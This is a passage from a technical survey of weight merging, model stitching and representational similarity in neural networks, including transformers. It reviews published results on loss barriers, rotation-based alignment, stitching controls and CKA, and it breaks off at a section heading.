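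The last row matters most for the question of shared units. Relu acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating a hidden layer would change the result. Nothing in the residual stream acts on entries separately, so rotating it leaves the result unchanged if each layer rotates the vectors back as it reads them and rotates its update before adding it. Entry 17 of one network's residual stream may therefore correspond to a mixture of many entries in another's. Some transformers use a version of norm that also subtracts the mean and applies trained scales, but the neighbouring weights can absorb both exactly.

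The residual stream is also more restrictive than an ordinary hidden layer in one respect. Every layer adds to the same vectors, so the same rotation has to be used throughout the network, whereas the units of a plain network can be reordered differently in each layer.

### Averaging two equivalent heads

*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out what averaging does to two attention heads that compute the same scores from different query and key weights. In the simplest possible head, the query and key weights are single numbers.

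| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 1.875 | 9.375 |

Every attention score in the averaged model is 56% too high. If both original models give two tokens scores of 2 and 0, the tokens' attention weights are 88% and 12%. In the averaged model, the scores are 3.125 and 0, and the weights are 96% and 4%.

In general, if B multiplies A's query weights by c and divides the key weights by c, averaging their weights multiplies the attention scores by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. This factor is 1 only when c = 1, and it grows without limit as c does. When c = −1, B's query and key weights are the negatives of A's, so the scores become zero and the head attends equally to all tokens. Rotations also shrink scores. In a two-dimensional head, if B's queries and keys are A's rotated by 90 degrees, averaging halves every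 score.

Maurya and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the products WQ WKᵀ and WV WO, then splitting each merged product into two factors. They merge only fine-tuned copies of one model, which already have the same head order and residual stream orientation, unlike models trained from different random starts.

### Early attempts

In *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023), Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues merged separately trained vision transformers and BERT language models. They found that a soft alignment, which can spread one unit of B over several units of A, worked better than one-to-one matching, whereas one-to-one matching had worked better in earlier experiments with simpler networks. The merged models performed better than plain averages, but they needed some further training to outperform the original models, and that training could have repaired a poor match.

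In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) merged all ten pairs from five BERT models that differed in both starting weights and data order. They matched units one-to-one by the correlation of their activations and did no further training. For attention, they first found the best matching of units within every possible pair of heads, then used the resulting match scores to decide which heads to pair. They applied a single reordering to the residual stream throughout the network. The method consistently lowered the barrier compared with plain averaging but did not remove it. They suggest that having a single order for the entire residual stream may make transformers hard to align.

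### Matching with rotations

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed the residual stream to rotate. They sort the changes that preserve a network's function into four classes, from the least to the most flexible:

- reorderings, for hidden units with most nonlinear functions
- "semi-permutations", which can also split one unit or head into several weighted copies
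- rotations and reflections, for the residual stream
- all invertible maps, for the query-key and value-output pairs.

They describe each class as contained in the next, which is not quite right, since splitting a unit into two halves is not a rotation. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the experiments.

Their version of weight matching needs no data and has three parts. For the residual stream, it collects all the weights that read from or write to the stream into a table R for each model, and finds the rotation O that minimises

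‖RA − RB O‖²

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of RBᵀ RA is U Σ Vᵀ, the best rotation is U Vᵀ. For a language model, R can include the table that assigns each token its first vector. Both models have a row for "cat", so the vocabulary provides known correspondences without any text.

For the attention heads, the method compares products instead of separate weights, which removes the ambiguity in the numerical example above. The cost of pairing head i of A with head j of B is

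‖QKi(A) − QKj(B)‖² + ‖OVi(A) − OVj(B)‖²

where QK and OV are the two products, after rotation. An assignment algorithm then finds the cheapest pairing. The feed-forward units go through the same kind of assignment as in *Git Re-Basin*. Since the best rotation depends on the pairings and the reverse, the method repeats these steps. In the vision transformers, the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

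Learned matching starts from this solution and improves it using the task loss. At each step, the procedure applies the current rotation and orders to B, mixes B with A at a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and measures the mixture's loss on a batch of training examples. It then adjusts only the rotation and orders to lower that loss, so the underlying weights stay fixed and both original models compute exactly what they did before.

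Theus and colleagues trained six-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four random seeds. They also trained two six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching (Verma and Elbayad's method) | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
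| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These were the first barrier-free merges of independently trained vision transformers. Merging the language models still left a barrier. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. A barrier of 0.41 therefore means about 1.5 times the originals' perplexity, and one of 1.57 means almost five times. The language result also comes from a single pair of models.

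The fourth row is a useful control because its method uses the task loss as much as the fifth row's does but can only reorder the residual stream. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than weight matching, which uses no data. Access to the loss is therefore not enough to remove the barrier. The rotation contributes something, as expected if networks share the geometry of the residual stream but not its axes.

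A rotation can also place a narrow network's vectors inside a wider space without changing their lengths. Theus and colleagues used this to merge two vision transformers, one with 256 entries in its residual stream and the other with 512. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, but mixtures weighted towards the larger one had no barrier. This is a weaker result than a flat loss along the whole path between the models, because the mixtures without a barrier consist mostly of a model that already works.

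### Finding a correspondence or creating one

Learned matching trains on the loss of the merged network, so it is partly designed to produce a low barrier. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space has 32,640 free parameters, and adjusting that many might make two networks compatible without uncovering anything they have in common. Theus and colleagues measured the barrier on test images, which rules out simple memorisation of the training images but doesn't rule out this possibility.

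Their analysis of what learned matching changes is somewhat reassuring, because learned matching stayed close to a solution that weight matching had found from the weights alone. It barely changed the orders that weight matching had given the heads and feed-forward units, and almost all the change was in the rotation. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space can be split into separate turns in 128 mutually perpendicular planes, so its size can be described by 128 angles. The angles of the weight-matched rotation were spread evenly around the circle, as one would expect if the two residual streams had unrelated orientations. Learning then corrected this rotation mostly by angles under 45 degrees.

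The starting point also mattered. Learned matching removed the barrier within one or two passes through the data when it started from the weight-matched solution, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when it didn't. If the procedure could make any two orientations compatible, a bad start should have hindered it less, though it may just be slow when it starts far from a solution.

The best evidence for a real correspondence is therefore the improvement from weight matching, which came before any training on the loss. Weight matching removed 79% of the barrier on CIFAR-10 and 64% in the language models. Learning then removed another 21% and 27%, respectively, but it is harder to say what this further reduction reflects.

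The corrections are also small only in a relative sense. A 45-degree turn leaves only half of a direction's squared length along its old line. In the planes with the largest corrections, a probe moved from one model to the other would point in very different directions depending on whether the weight-matched or the learned rotation was used. The merging experiments can't settle which rotation is right, because a low barrier doesn't show that the learned rotation maps A's activations onto B's.

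Testing a third network would help settle this, as in Ito and colleagues' check on image classifiers. Theus and colleagues cite that work but leave merging more than two transformers to future research. It would also help to measure how strongly each network's weights respond to the other's activations, since a learned rotation might lower the loss partly by keeping the two networks' signals apart, as in the very wide classifiers.

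Theus and colleagues also tried soft reorderings, which blend units. These often improved the midpoint, but the transformed B no longer computed quite the same function, so the improvement is weaker evidence of what the original networks shared.

### Learning rates

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, repeated the matching on small GPT-2-style models trained with several learning rates. The models again had six layers but were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Higher learning rates tended to give lower barriers with all three methods they tried: plain averaging, weight matching and learned matching. No mixture had a lower loss than the original models. The paper extends the earlier result to new text, but it is not an independent replication because Alexander Theus, the first author of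 the earlier paper, is an equal contributor to this one.

The rest of the study, mostly on image classifiers, suggests why the learning rate matters. Zhang and colleagues combine several training settings into one measure of how much randomness training contains:

η / (B(1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in a batch, and μ is the momentum, which controls how much each step continues the previous ones. Copies of a network that split partway through training merged best when this measure was moderately high. The pattern was similar for independently trained ResNet-18 networks after weight matching. Higher learning rates made them easier to align, up to a point.

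Zhang and colleagues compared the split copies of ResNet-18 using centred kernel alignment and found that higher learning rates gave larger gains from merging but less similar activations. They measured gains by how far the merged network outperformed its parents. This differs from measuring the barrier, because combining two networks helps more when they make different mistakes. The result is still evidence against treating merging success as a direct measure of how similar two networks are. For the transformers, it means that a barrier of 0.41 or 1.57 reflects the training recipe as well as the architecture.

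### Models with a billion parameters or more

Theus and colleagues tested only small models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) merged separately pretrained, published models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Li and Shen first use weight matching to set the order of the heads and feed-forward units. They keep that order and then jointly learn the rotation of the residual stream and the invertible maps inside each head.

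They also transform both models instead of only one. This reaches no solutions that transforming one model could not, because only the difference between the two transformations matters. It still lowered the barriers, from 0.28 to 0.23 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. So part of the barrier that remained when only one model was transformed was there because the search had failed to find a better transformation.

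The table shows the results on WikiText for the learned version. Perplexities are for the two originals and the plain average after matching.

| Models | Barrier, unmatched | Barrier, matched | Perplexity, originals | Perplexity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
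| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

So separately pretrained models can be merged in weight space at this scale, and matched averages are far better than unmatched ones. Li and Shen take this as a sign that networks converge on similar solutions in weight space itself, but there are several reasons to be more cautious.

Unlike in the small models, weight matching alone did not lower the barrier here. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia pair it gave a barrier of 4.75, slightly worse than no matching, and for the 410-million pair it raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65. Nearly all the improvement came from training on the loss. It isn't clear why weight matching worked for Theus and colleagues but not here. One possible reason is that their pairs shared a dataset and a training recipe, while Li and Shen's pairs generally differed in their training text. The learned part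 is also much larger here. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, one rotation and the maps inside 128 heads have up to 19 million adjustable numbers, which Li and Shen fitted on about 400 million tokens of WikiText.

Some of that fitting seems to have gone into learning WikiText. The originals can't improve, because the transformations preserve their function, but mixtures close to them did. A mixture of 90% of one 1-billion-parameter Pythia and 10% of the other had a perplexity of about 13, while either original had almost 18. Before matching, similar mixtures had a perplexity of about 24. The originals are therefore a lenient standard for judging the midpoint between the two models. Its loss is 0.54 higher than the best mixture's, more than twice the reported barrier.

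The merged models also lost much of what the originals could do on other tests.

| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Everyday physics (PIQA) | Science (SciQ) | School science (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Unmatched average | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Matched average | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first test and about 25% on the other two. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not yet mean the merged model keeps its abilities. They suggest a longer search on more text might help.

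It is also unclear how independent the pairs were. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. Li and Shen do not report whether the two models' starting weights differed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gives 1234 as the random seed of the original 410-million-parameter Pythia, and Tang and colleagues give the same seed for the 160-million-parameter one. If the models trained on deduplicated text also used this seed, both models in a pair started from identical weights. Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiments showed that sharing random starting weights is rarely enough for large networks to merge, but it could make matching easier.

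*PolyPythias* (2025) makes a cleaner test possible at smaller sizes. It provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, including 410 million parameters, and the seeds in its main series change both the starting weights and the data order. Running learned matching on three or more of these runs would address both the independence of the pairs and the three-network check. So far, the largest of these language-model merges with documented differences in starting weights are Verma and Elbayad's BERT pairs, at about 110 million parameters, and a barrier remained in those.

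Scale does not seem to be the main obstacle. In Li and Shen's Pythia results, the barrier after matching showed no steady trend with size: it was 0.06 at 70 million parameters, 0.37 at 410 million and 0.18 at 6.9 billion. Their larger vision transformers merged better, with the barrier falling from 1.11 for the small version to 0.66 for the large one. But the large version's accuracy on ImageNet still fell to 69% at the worst point on the line between the two original models, which scored 86% and 83%.

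### Models of different sizes and families

All but one of these merges combine models of the same shape. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, averaged Qwen language models of different sizes without any matching. They either padded the smaller model, mostly with zeros, to the larger one's shape or cut the larger one down. Mixing a padded 14-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one gave an average benchmark score of 75.3%, compared with 70.4% and 74.2% for the originals.

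This is weak evidence of a common structure, because the successful mixtures contained only 1% to 5% of one of the models. Mixtures closer to equal often collapsed, as expected of unmatched networks. Fan and colleagues also chose the mixing ratio by its benchmark performance, which favours ratios that scored well by chance. A network can tolerate a small amount of another's weights, and sometimes gain a point from them, without the two representing anything in the same way.

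Merging becomes harder still between families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, argue that averaging their weights has no clear meaning, because the models differ in depth, width and the design of their attention and feed-forward layers. Even layers with the same role may use different coordinates. Methods for combining such models therefore mostly go around the weights:

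- FuseLLM and FuseChat train one model to imitate the outputs of several others.
- GaC, PackLLM and UniTE keep all the models running and combine their predictions for each next token.
- HeteroFusion, Chen and colleagues' own method, trains a separate network to translate fine-tuning changes from one family to another.

HeteroFusion comes closest to a merge, though it works on LoRA adapters, not whole models. Its translating network reads adapters from several Qwen models, for example, pairs their layers with layers of the same type in a Llama model, and predicts a correction to the Llama model's own adapter. On six tests of identifying named entities, their types and the relations between them, the resulting Llama model averaged an F1 score of 71.4, compared with 63.2 for FuseLLM and 41.8 for UniTE. Llama models fine-tuned directly on each task scored 78.4.

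That transfer is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues train the translating network on examples that include the source models' tasks. The Llama model could acquire some of the skill from those examples rather than from the Qwen adapters. Imitating outputs and combining predictions work for any two competent models, whatever their internals look like. None of these methods tests whether a Llama and a Qwen model share a representation, and none produces a weight average of the two.

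## Joining half of one network to half of another

Merging combines every layer at once, so a failed merge doesn't show where two networks differ. Stitching tests one layer at a time and leaves both networks' weights unchanged.

### How stitching works

The experimenter freezes both networks, cuts each at a chosen layer ℓ, and trains only a small layer that connects the early layers of network A (the sender) to the late layers of network B (the receiver). This connecting layer usually computes weighted sums of the sender's units plus a constant. It applies the same weights and constants at every position in an image network and to every token in a transformer.

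Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of this hybrid minus the receiver's own loss:

penalty = min over s of L(B>ℓ ∘ s ∘ A≤ℓ) − L(B)

A≤ℓ stands for A's layers up to ℓ, s for the connecting layer and B>ℓ for B's remaining layers. If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3 points means B's accuracy falls by 3 points when A's early layers replace its own. The penalty is negative if the hybrid has a lower loss than B.

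A stitch can succeed even when the networks' units don't match, because the connecting layer can undo a reordering, a rotation or any other invertible linear map. The networks can also differ in width or design. The coexistence that lets very wide networks merge cannot explain a successful stitch, because B's early layers are absent and only A's signal reaches the connecting layer. Stitching doesn't show whether the networks' weights correspond, and success at one layer doesn't guarantee success at the next.

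### Networks that can exchange halves

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. The receiving network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an error of 43% on ImageNet. Connecting another network's early layers directly to AlexNet's later layers raised the error above 99%. The table shows the error with a trained connecting layer.

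| Sender's training images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Places, a collection of scenes | 43% | 47% | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| Both | 43% | 46% | 47% | 49% | 52% |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable whatever the sender had learned to recognise, while the fifth depended on the task.

Bansal and colleagues applied the test to networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained two copies of each of six image classifiers on CIFAR-10-style pictures, including ResNets of several sizes and a vision transformer. They could join every pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. They conjecture that ordinary training almost always produces networks with this property, which they call stitching connectivity.

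Changing the training objective made little difference either. Some networks learn features from unlabelled images, and a simple classifier is then added on top. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues joined each of three such networks to one trained with labels throughout, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. A network that had learned only to separate animals from objects could supply the first half of a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier with no penalty.

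A control experiment used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high at later layers, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task by itself. But the untrained sender also did well at the earliest layers, so a good result at those layers shows only that the sender has preserved most of the information in the image.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), an independent study from the same year, found much the same. Pairs of ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all their accuracy when joined at most layers, and at least 80% of it at the worst layer. Wider networks kept even more of their accuracy.

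### Joins that should have failed

While Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every layer of one network to every layer of the other, using all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The hybrid reached roughly 90% accuracy whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep, relative to the length of its network, as the receiver's layer. This held even when the sender's last block fed the receiver's first. The researchers had expected each layer to fit one or two counterparts at a similar depth.

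They offer two explanations. A late layer still contains the class of the image, which may be all the receiver needs. Alternatively, the connecting layer may produce activations unlike any the receiver normally has, which happen to trigger the right answer. Their attempt to distinguish between these explanations was inconclusive. Joining an early layer of the sender to a late layer of the receiver usually failed, so requiring success in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega do, would rule out most of these distant pairs.

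In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built senders that could not have the information the receiver was trained to use. The receiver classified grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, while the sender had learned to classify plain coloured squares. They also trained and tested the connecting layer on coloured squares, with each colour standing for a digit and no digit images in the data. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every layer where they joined the networks.

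They then replaced the sender with random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make many examples of each. These also worked as input to the digit classifier. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same procedure reached only 4% to 5% accuracy when the input was inserted before the first or second block of layers, but 97% before the third and 100% from the fourth on. The ResNet-50 itself scores 76% on real photographs. In another experiment, an ImageNet network supplied the input to the final layer of a birdsong classifier, and the hybrid sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy. The birdsong network scored 78% on birdsong.

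These experiments are unusual because the connecting layer trains on data that the receiver never learned to classify. Smith and colleagues also ran a more conventional test using digits on coloured backgrounds, where both the digit's shape and the background colour indicated the class. A sender trained to use colour could be connected successfully at every layer to a receiver trained to use shape, although some information about shape could have passed through the sender.

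### Why training on the task is too lenient

Suppose B's late half outputs "cat" when unit 1 is more active than unit 2, and "dog" otherwise. Different cats produce activations in B such as (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), depending on their coat and pose. A's layer holds a single number, a, which is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The connecting layer could turn a into (10a, −10a).

| | Activations for a cat | Lead of "cat" over "dog" | Loss |
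|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid | (10, −10) | 20 | 0.000000002 |

The hybrid classifies every cat and dog correctly, though A has no information about coats or poses. If B's units use ReLU, B could never produce the activations (10, −10) itself, because ReLU has no negative outputs. But the loss is far lower at (10, −10) than at (3, 1), so training on the task pushes the connecting layer towards such activations.

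The same thing can happen with more classes. If the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, the connecting layer only has to move each cluster to where the receiver classifies it correctly. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as no centre is a weighted average of the others (with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative). Ten random points in a layer with hundreds of units almost always meet this condition, which is why clustered noise works so well.

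It also explains an odder result from Smith and colleagues. They joined a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The hybrid learned the shifted labels, especially at later layers. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random vectors, so that the clusters began to overlap.

Stitching at late layers is almost guaranteed to work, because the late layers of any good classifier separate the classes well. Stitching at the earliest layers works even if the sending network is untrained. So tests at the middle layers are probably the most informative.

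Bansal and colleagues also used stitching to rank representations. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, which they took to mean that more data produces a better version of the same representation. But Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which each network's early layers improved the other when the two were joined at certain layers. Two representations can't each be better than the other, so part of the gain must come from the connecting layer.

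### Fitting the connecting layer to activations

Csiszárik and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which they call direct matching. It runs the same inputs through both networks and chooses the connecting layer T that minimises

Σ ‖T(hA) − hB‖²

where hA and hB are the two networks' activations at the cut. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. It uses neither the labels nor B's late half, so T cannot search for activations that merely produce the right answer. The hybrid did fairly well at many layers but collapsed at several where a task-trained connecting layer had succeeded.

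Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how often each method identified the correct layer as the most similar to a given layer. The correct layer is the given layer itself when the comparison is within one network, and the layer in the same position when it is with another network.

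| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Fitted directly, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Fitted directly, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

A measure that often rates a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself does not measure similarity. The task-trained connecting layers started from the direct fit, so training on the task must have moved them away from the right answer. Every method gives poor results between transformer networks, which may be because neighbouring layers in a transformer are hard to tell apart.

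Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the connecting layers produce abnormal activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's activations on CIFAR-10 from its activations on unrelated images. The detectors separated most of the task-trained hybrids' activations from the receiver's normal ones, often completely. This happened even for some layers joined to themselves, where leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect solution. Directly fitted connecting layers that gave good accuracy kept the activations within the normal range.

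This matters for oversight tools such as probes. A probe built on B was trained only on B's normal activations, so there is little reason to trust its output on activations from a task-trained connecting layer, even if the hybrid classifies every image correctly.

Direct fitting can be too strict, however. It mainly reduces error along directions in which B's activations vary a lot, whether or not B's late half uses them. A small error along a direction that the late half depends on can then ruin the output, so a failed direct fit is weak evidence that two networks differ. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on the task is still useful for detecting differences, because if even this lenient method fails, the representations are probably incompatible.

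### What each network ignores

Both methods check whether B can use A's activations. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) call this forward compatibility and add a second requirement, backward compatibility, which concerns the inputs that A cannot tell apart. If B responds differently to two such inputs, the networks ignore different things.

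The earlier example of two inputs that are always equal in the training data shows how such a difference can stay hidden. If A's layer holds x1 and B's layer holds x2, a connecting layer that copies the number has no error on this data, whether the experimenter fits it directly or trains it on the task. But A's layer holds 3 for both (3, 3) and (3, −5). On the second input, B's own layer holds −5, while the hybrid passes on 3.

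To find such inputs for real networks, Athanasiadis and colleagues start with random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in A's early half as a chosen training image does. They train the connecting layer to reproduce B's own response to these synthetic images, then test the hybrid on ordinary images. In the small example, if x2 varies randomly around zero in the synthetic inputs, A's number no longer predicts B's, and the best connecting layer always outputs zero.

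They joined four senders to the same ResNet-18 receiver, which they had trained on CIFAR-10:

- the receiver itself
- a network with a different random start
- a network that learned its features without labels
- a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel gave away the class.

Under ordinary stitching, all four senders agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers, including the one that relied on the pixel. The same was true of direct fitting, so staying within the receiver's normal range of activations doesn't solve the problem. Under the new test, the pixel network's agreement quickly fell to chance, and agreement declined more steeply from each sender in the list to the next. Even networks that differ only in their random start therefore look less alike than ordinary stitching suggests.

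The new test works only if the connecting layer learns from B's responses. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained it on the correct labels instead, the pixel network appeared compatible again, because the labels contain no information about what B ignores.

The study also compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which are trained on images altered to fool them. The two kinds had appeared similar under ordinary stitching on normal images. Under the new test, two robust networks agreed with each other more than any other combination, including two ordinary networks. Ordinary training seems to leave each network with its own blind spots, and training for robustness seems to remove some of them.

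The test may be too severe for some purposes. The synthetic pictures can look nothing like photographs, and two networks could respond differently to them but use the same features on every image they process in practice. For an overseer, though, unusual inputs are often the ones that matter. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reference measure for judging which test best reflects similarity, and they studied only image classifiers.

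### Similarity scores and stitching error

In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove a link between geometric similarity and stitching. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error, and let ε be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of B's activations from A's. Let κ be the largest factor by which B's late half can magnify a difference between two activations. Then the best linear stitch satisfies

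stitching error ≤ R + κ²ε + 2κ√(εR) = (√R + κ√ε)²

The proof uses the directly fitted connecting layer. This layer's output differs from B's activations by ε on average, and B's late half amplifies this error by a factor of at most κ. The amplified error adds to B's original error, R. Since ε falls as a measure closely related to centred kernel alignment rises, high similarity guarantees a good stitch if κ is small. With R = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 for κ = 1 but 1.44 for κ = 10. Deep networks can amplify differences greatly, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful at early layers.

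Two layers can stitch well and still have a low similarity score. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random-noise units to a layer. This lowers its similarity score, but a connecting layer can give the extra units zero weight. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, the similarity score ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

Insulla and colleagues also prove that if B's late half is only a linear output layer, the best stitching error equals the error A could reach with its own linear output layer. That error doesn't depend on B, so stitching just before the final classifier measures how good A's representation is, not whether it resembles B's.

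### Controls for a stitching experiment

*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) and *NinaXander* (2026), which connects language models of different families, both treat whether two networks' representations are similar as a separate question from whether one network can successfully use the other's. A stitching result can still be good evidence of similar representations if the experiment rules out other explanations.

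| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| An untrained sender | Whether the connecting layer and receiver can do the task without learned features |
| A network joined to itself | How much accuracy the connecting layer adds or loses on its own |
| Layers at different depths | Whether corresponding layers fit better than others |
| Stitching in both directions | Whether either layer lacks task information that the other has |
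| Clustered noise, or a sender trained on a different cue | Whether well-separated classes are enough |
| A connecting layer fitted without labels | Whether success depends on abnormal activations |
| Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart | Whether the networks ignore the same things |

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, used several of these controls on two large 24-layer vision models trained very differently. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text. The task was to classify satellite photographs.

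| Sender and receiver | Joined at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 to itself | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 to itself | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 to DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The first two rows are needed to rule out the possibility that the hybrids' accuracy rose because the connecting layer learned the task. The hybrids beat both self-joined models, so the two models are compatible enough to be usefully combined. But Mai and colleagues attribute the advantage to complementary strengths, which means the two models do not contain quite the same information.

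A stitch can also fail for reasons unrelated to the representations. When DINOv2 fed SigLIP2 at layer 2, training the connecting layer on the task from a random start gave 25.1% accuracy. Training it first to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, and then on the task, gave 51.7%. That result also required a connecting layer with its own hidden layer, since a purely linear one reached only 26.1%. Fitting the connecting layer directly to the activations at the cut left tiny errors that the remaining layers magnified.

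Mai and colleagues also trained a connecting layer at layer 22 on 1.1 million unlabeled general images, only to match SigLIP2's final features. A linear classifier on the hybrid's output then scored 53.8% on the satellite photographs, almost the same as when the connecting layer was trained on satellite images (54.7%). The connecting layer could not have exploited the classes, because its training did not use them. This result is better evidence of a general correspondence than a task-trained stitch is, although only the last two of SigLIP2's 24 layers remained after the join.

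## Do larger models represent data more alike?

Merging and stitching experiments usually cover a few models at a time. Similarity scores need only the models' activations on matching inputs, so researchers can compare dozens of models of different designs and ask whether agreement grows as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that it does. They proposed that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

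They expected convergence for three reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also worked out what an idealised learner would do if its task were to tell which observations occur close together in time. The similarity it gives to two observations a and b is

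⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b each occur 1% of the time and together 0.5% of the time, the logarithm is log 50, or about 3.9. If they are unrelated, it is 0. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the learned similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information cannot converge completely.

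### Two measures of similarity

Both main measures compare how each model relates the inputs to one another, so the models may have different numbers of units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table K for each model, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. After centring, which makes every row and column average zero, the score is

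CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where the angle brackets have the same meaning as in weight matching and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale.

Neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are close together. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, the overlap over n inputs is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose that three models each place six inputs on a line, and take k = 1.

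| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear | Overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

B swaps the vehicles with the fruit but keeps every pair together, so each input has the same nearest neighbour as in A even though the overall layout differs. C keeps A's overall layout, but the dog is closest to the car, and only the cat and the pear keep their nearest neighbours. Two studies of the same models can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different measures.

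### The evidence of 2024

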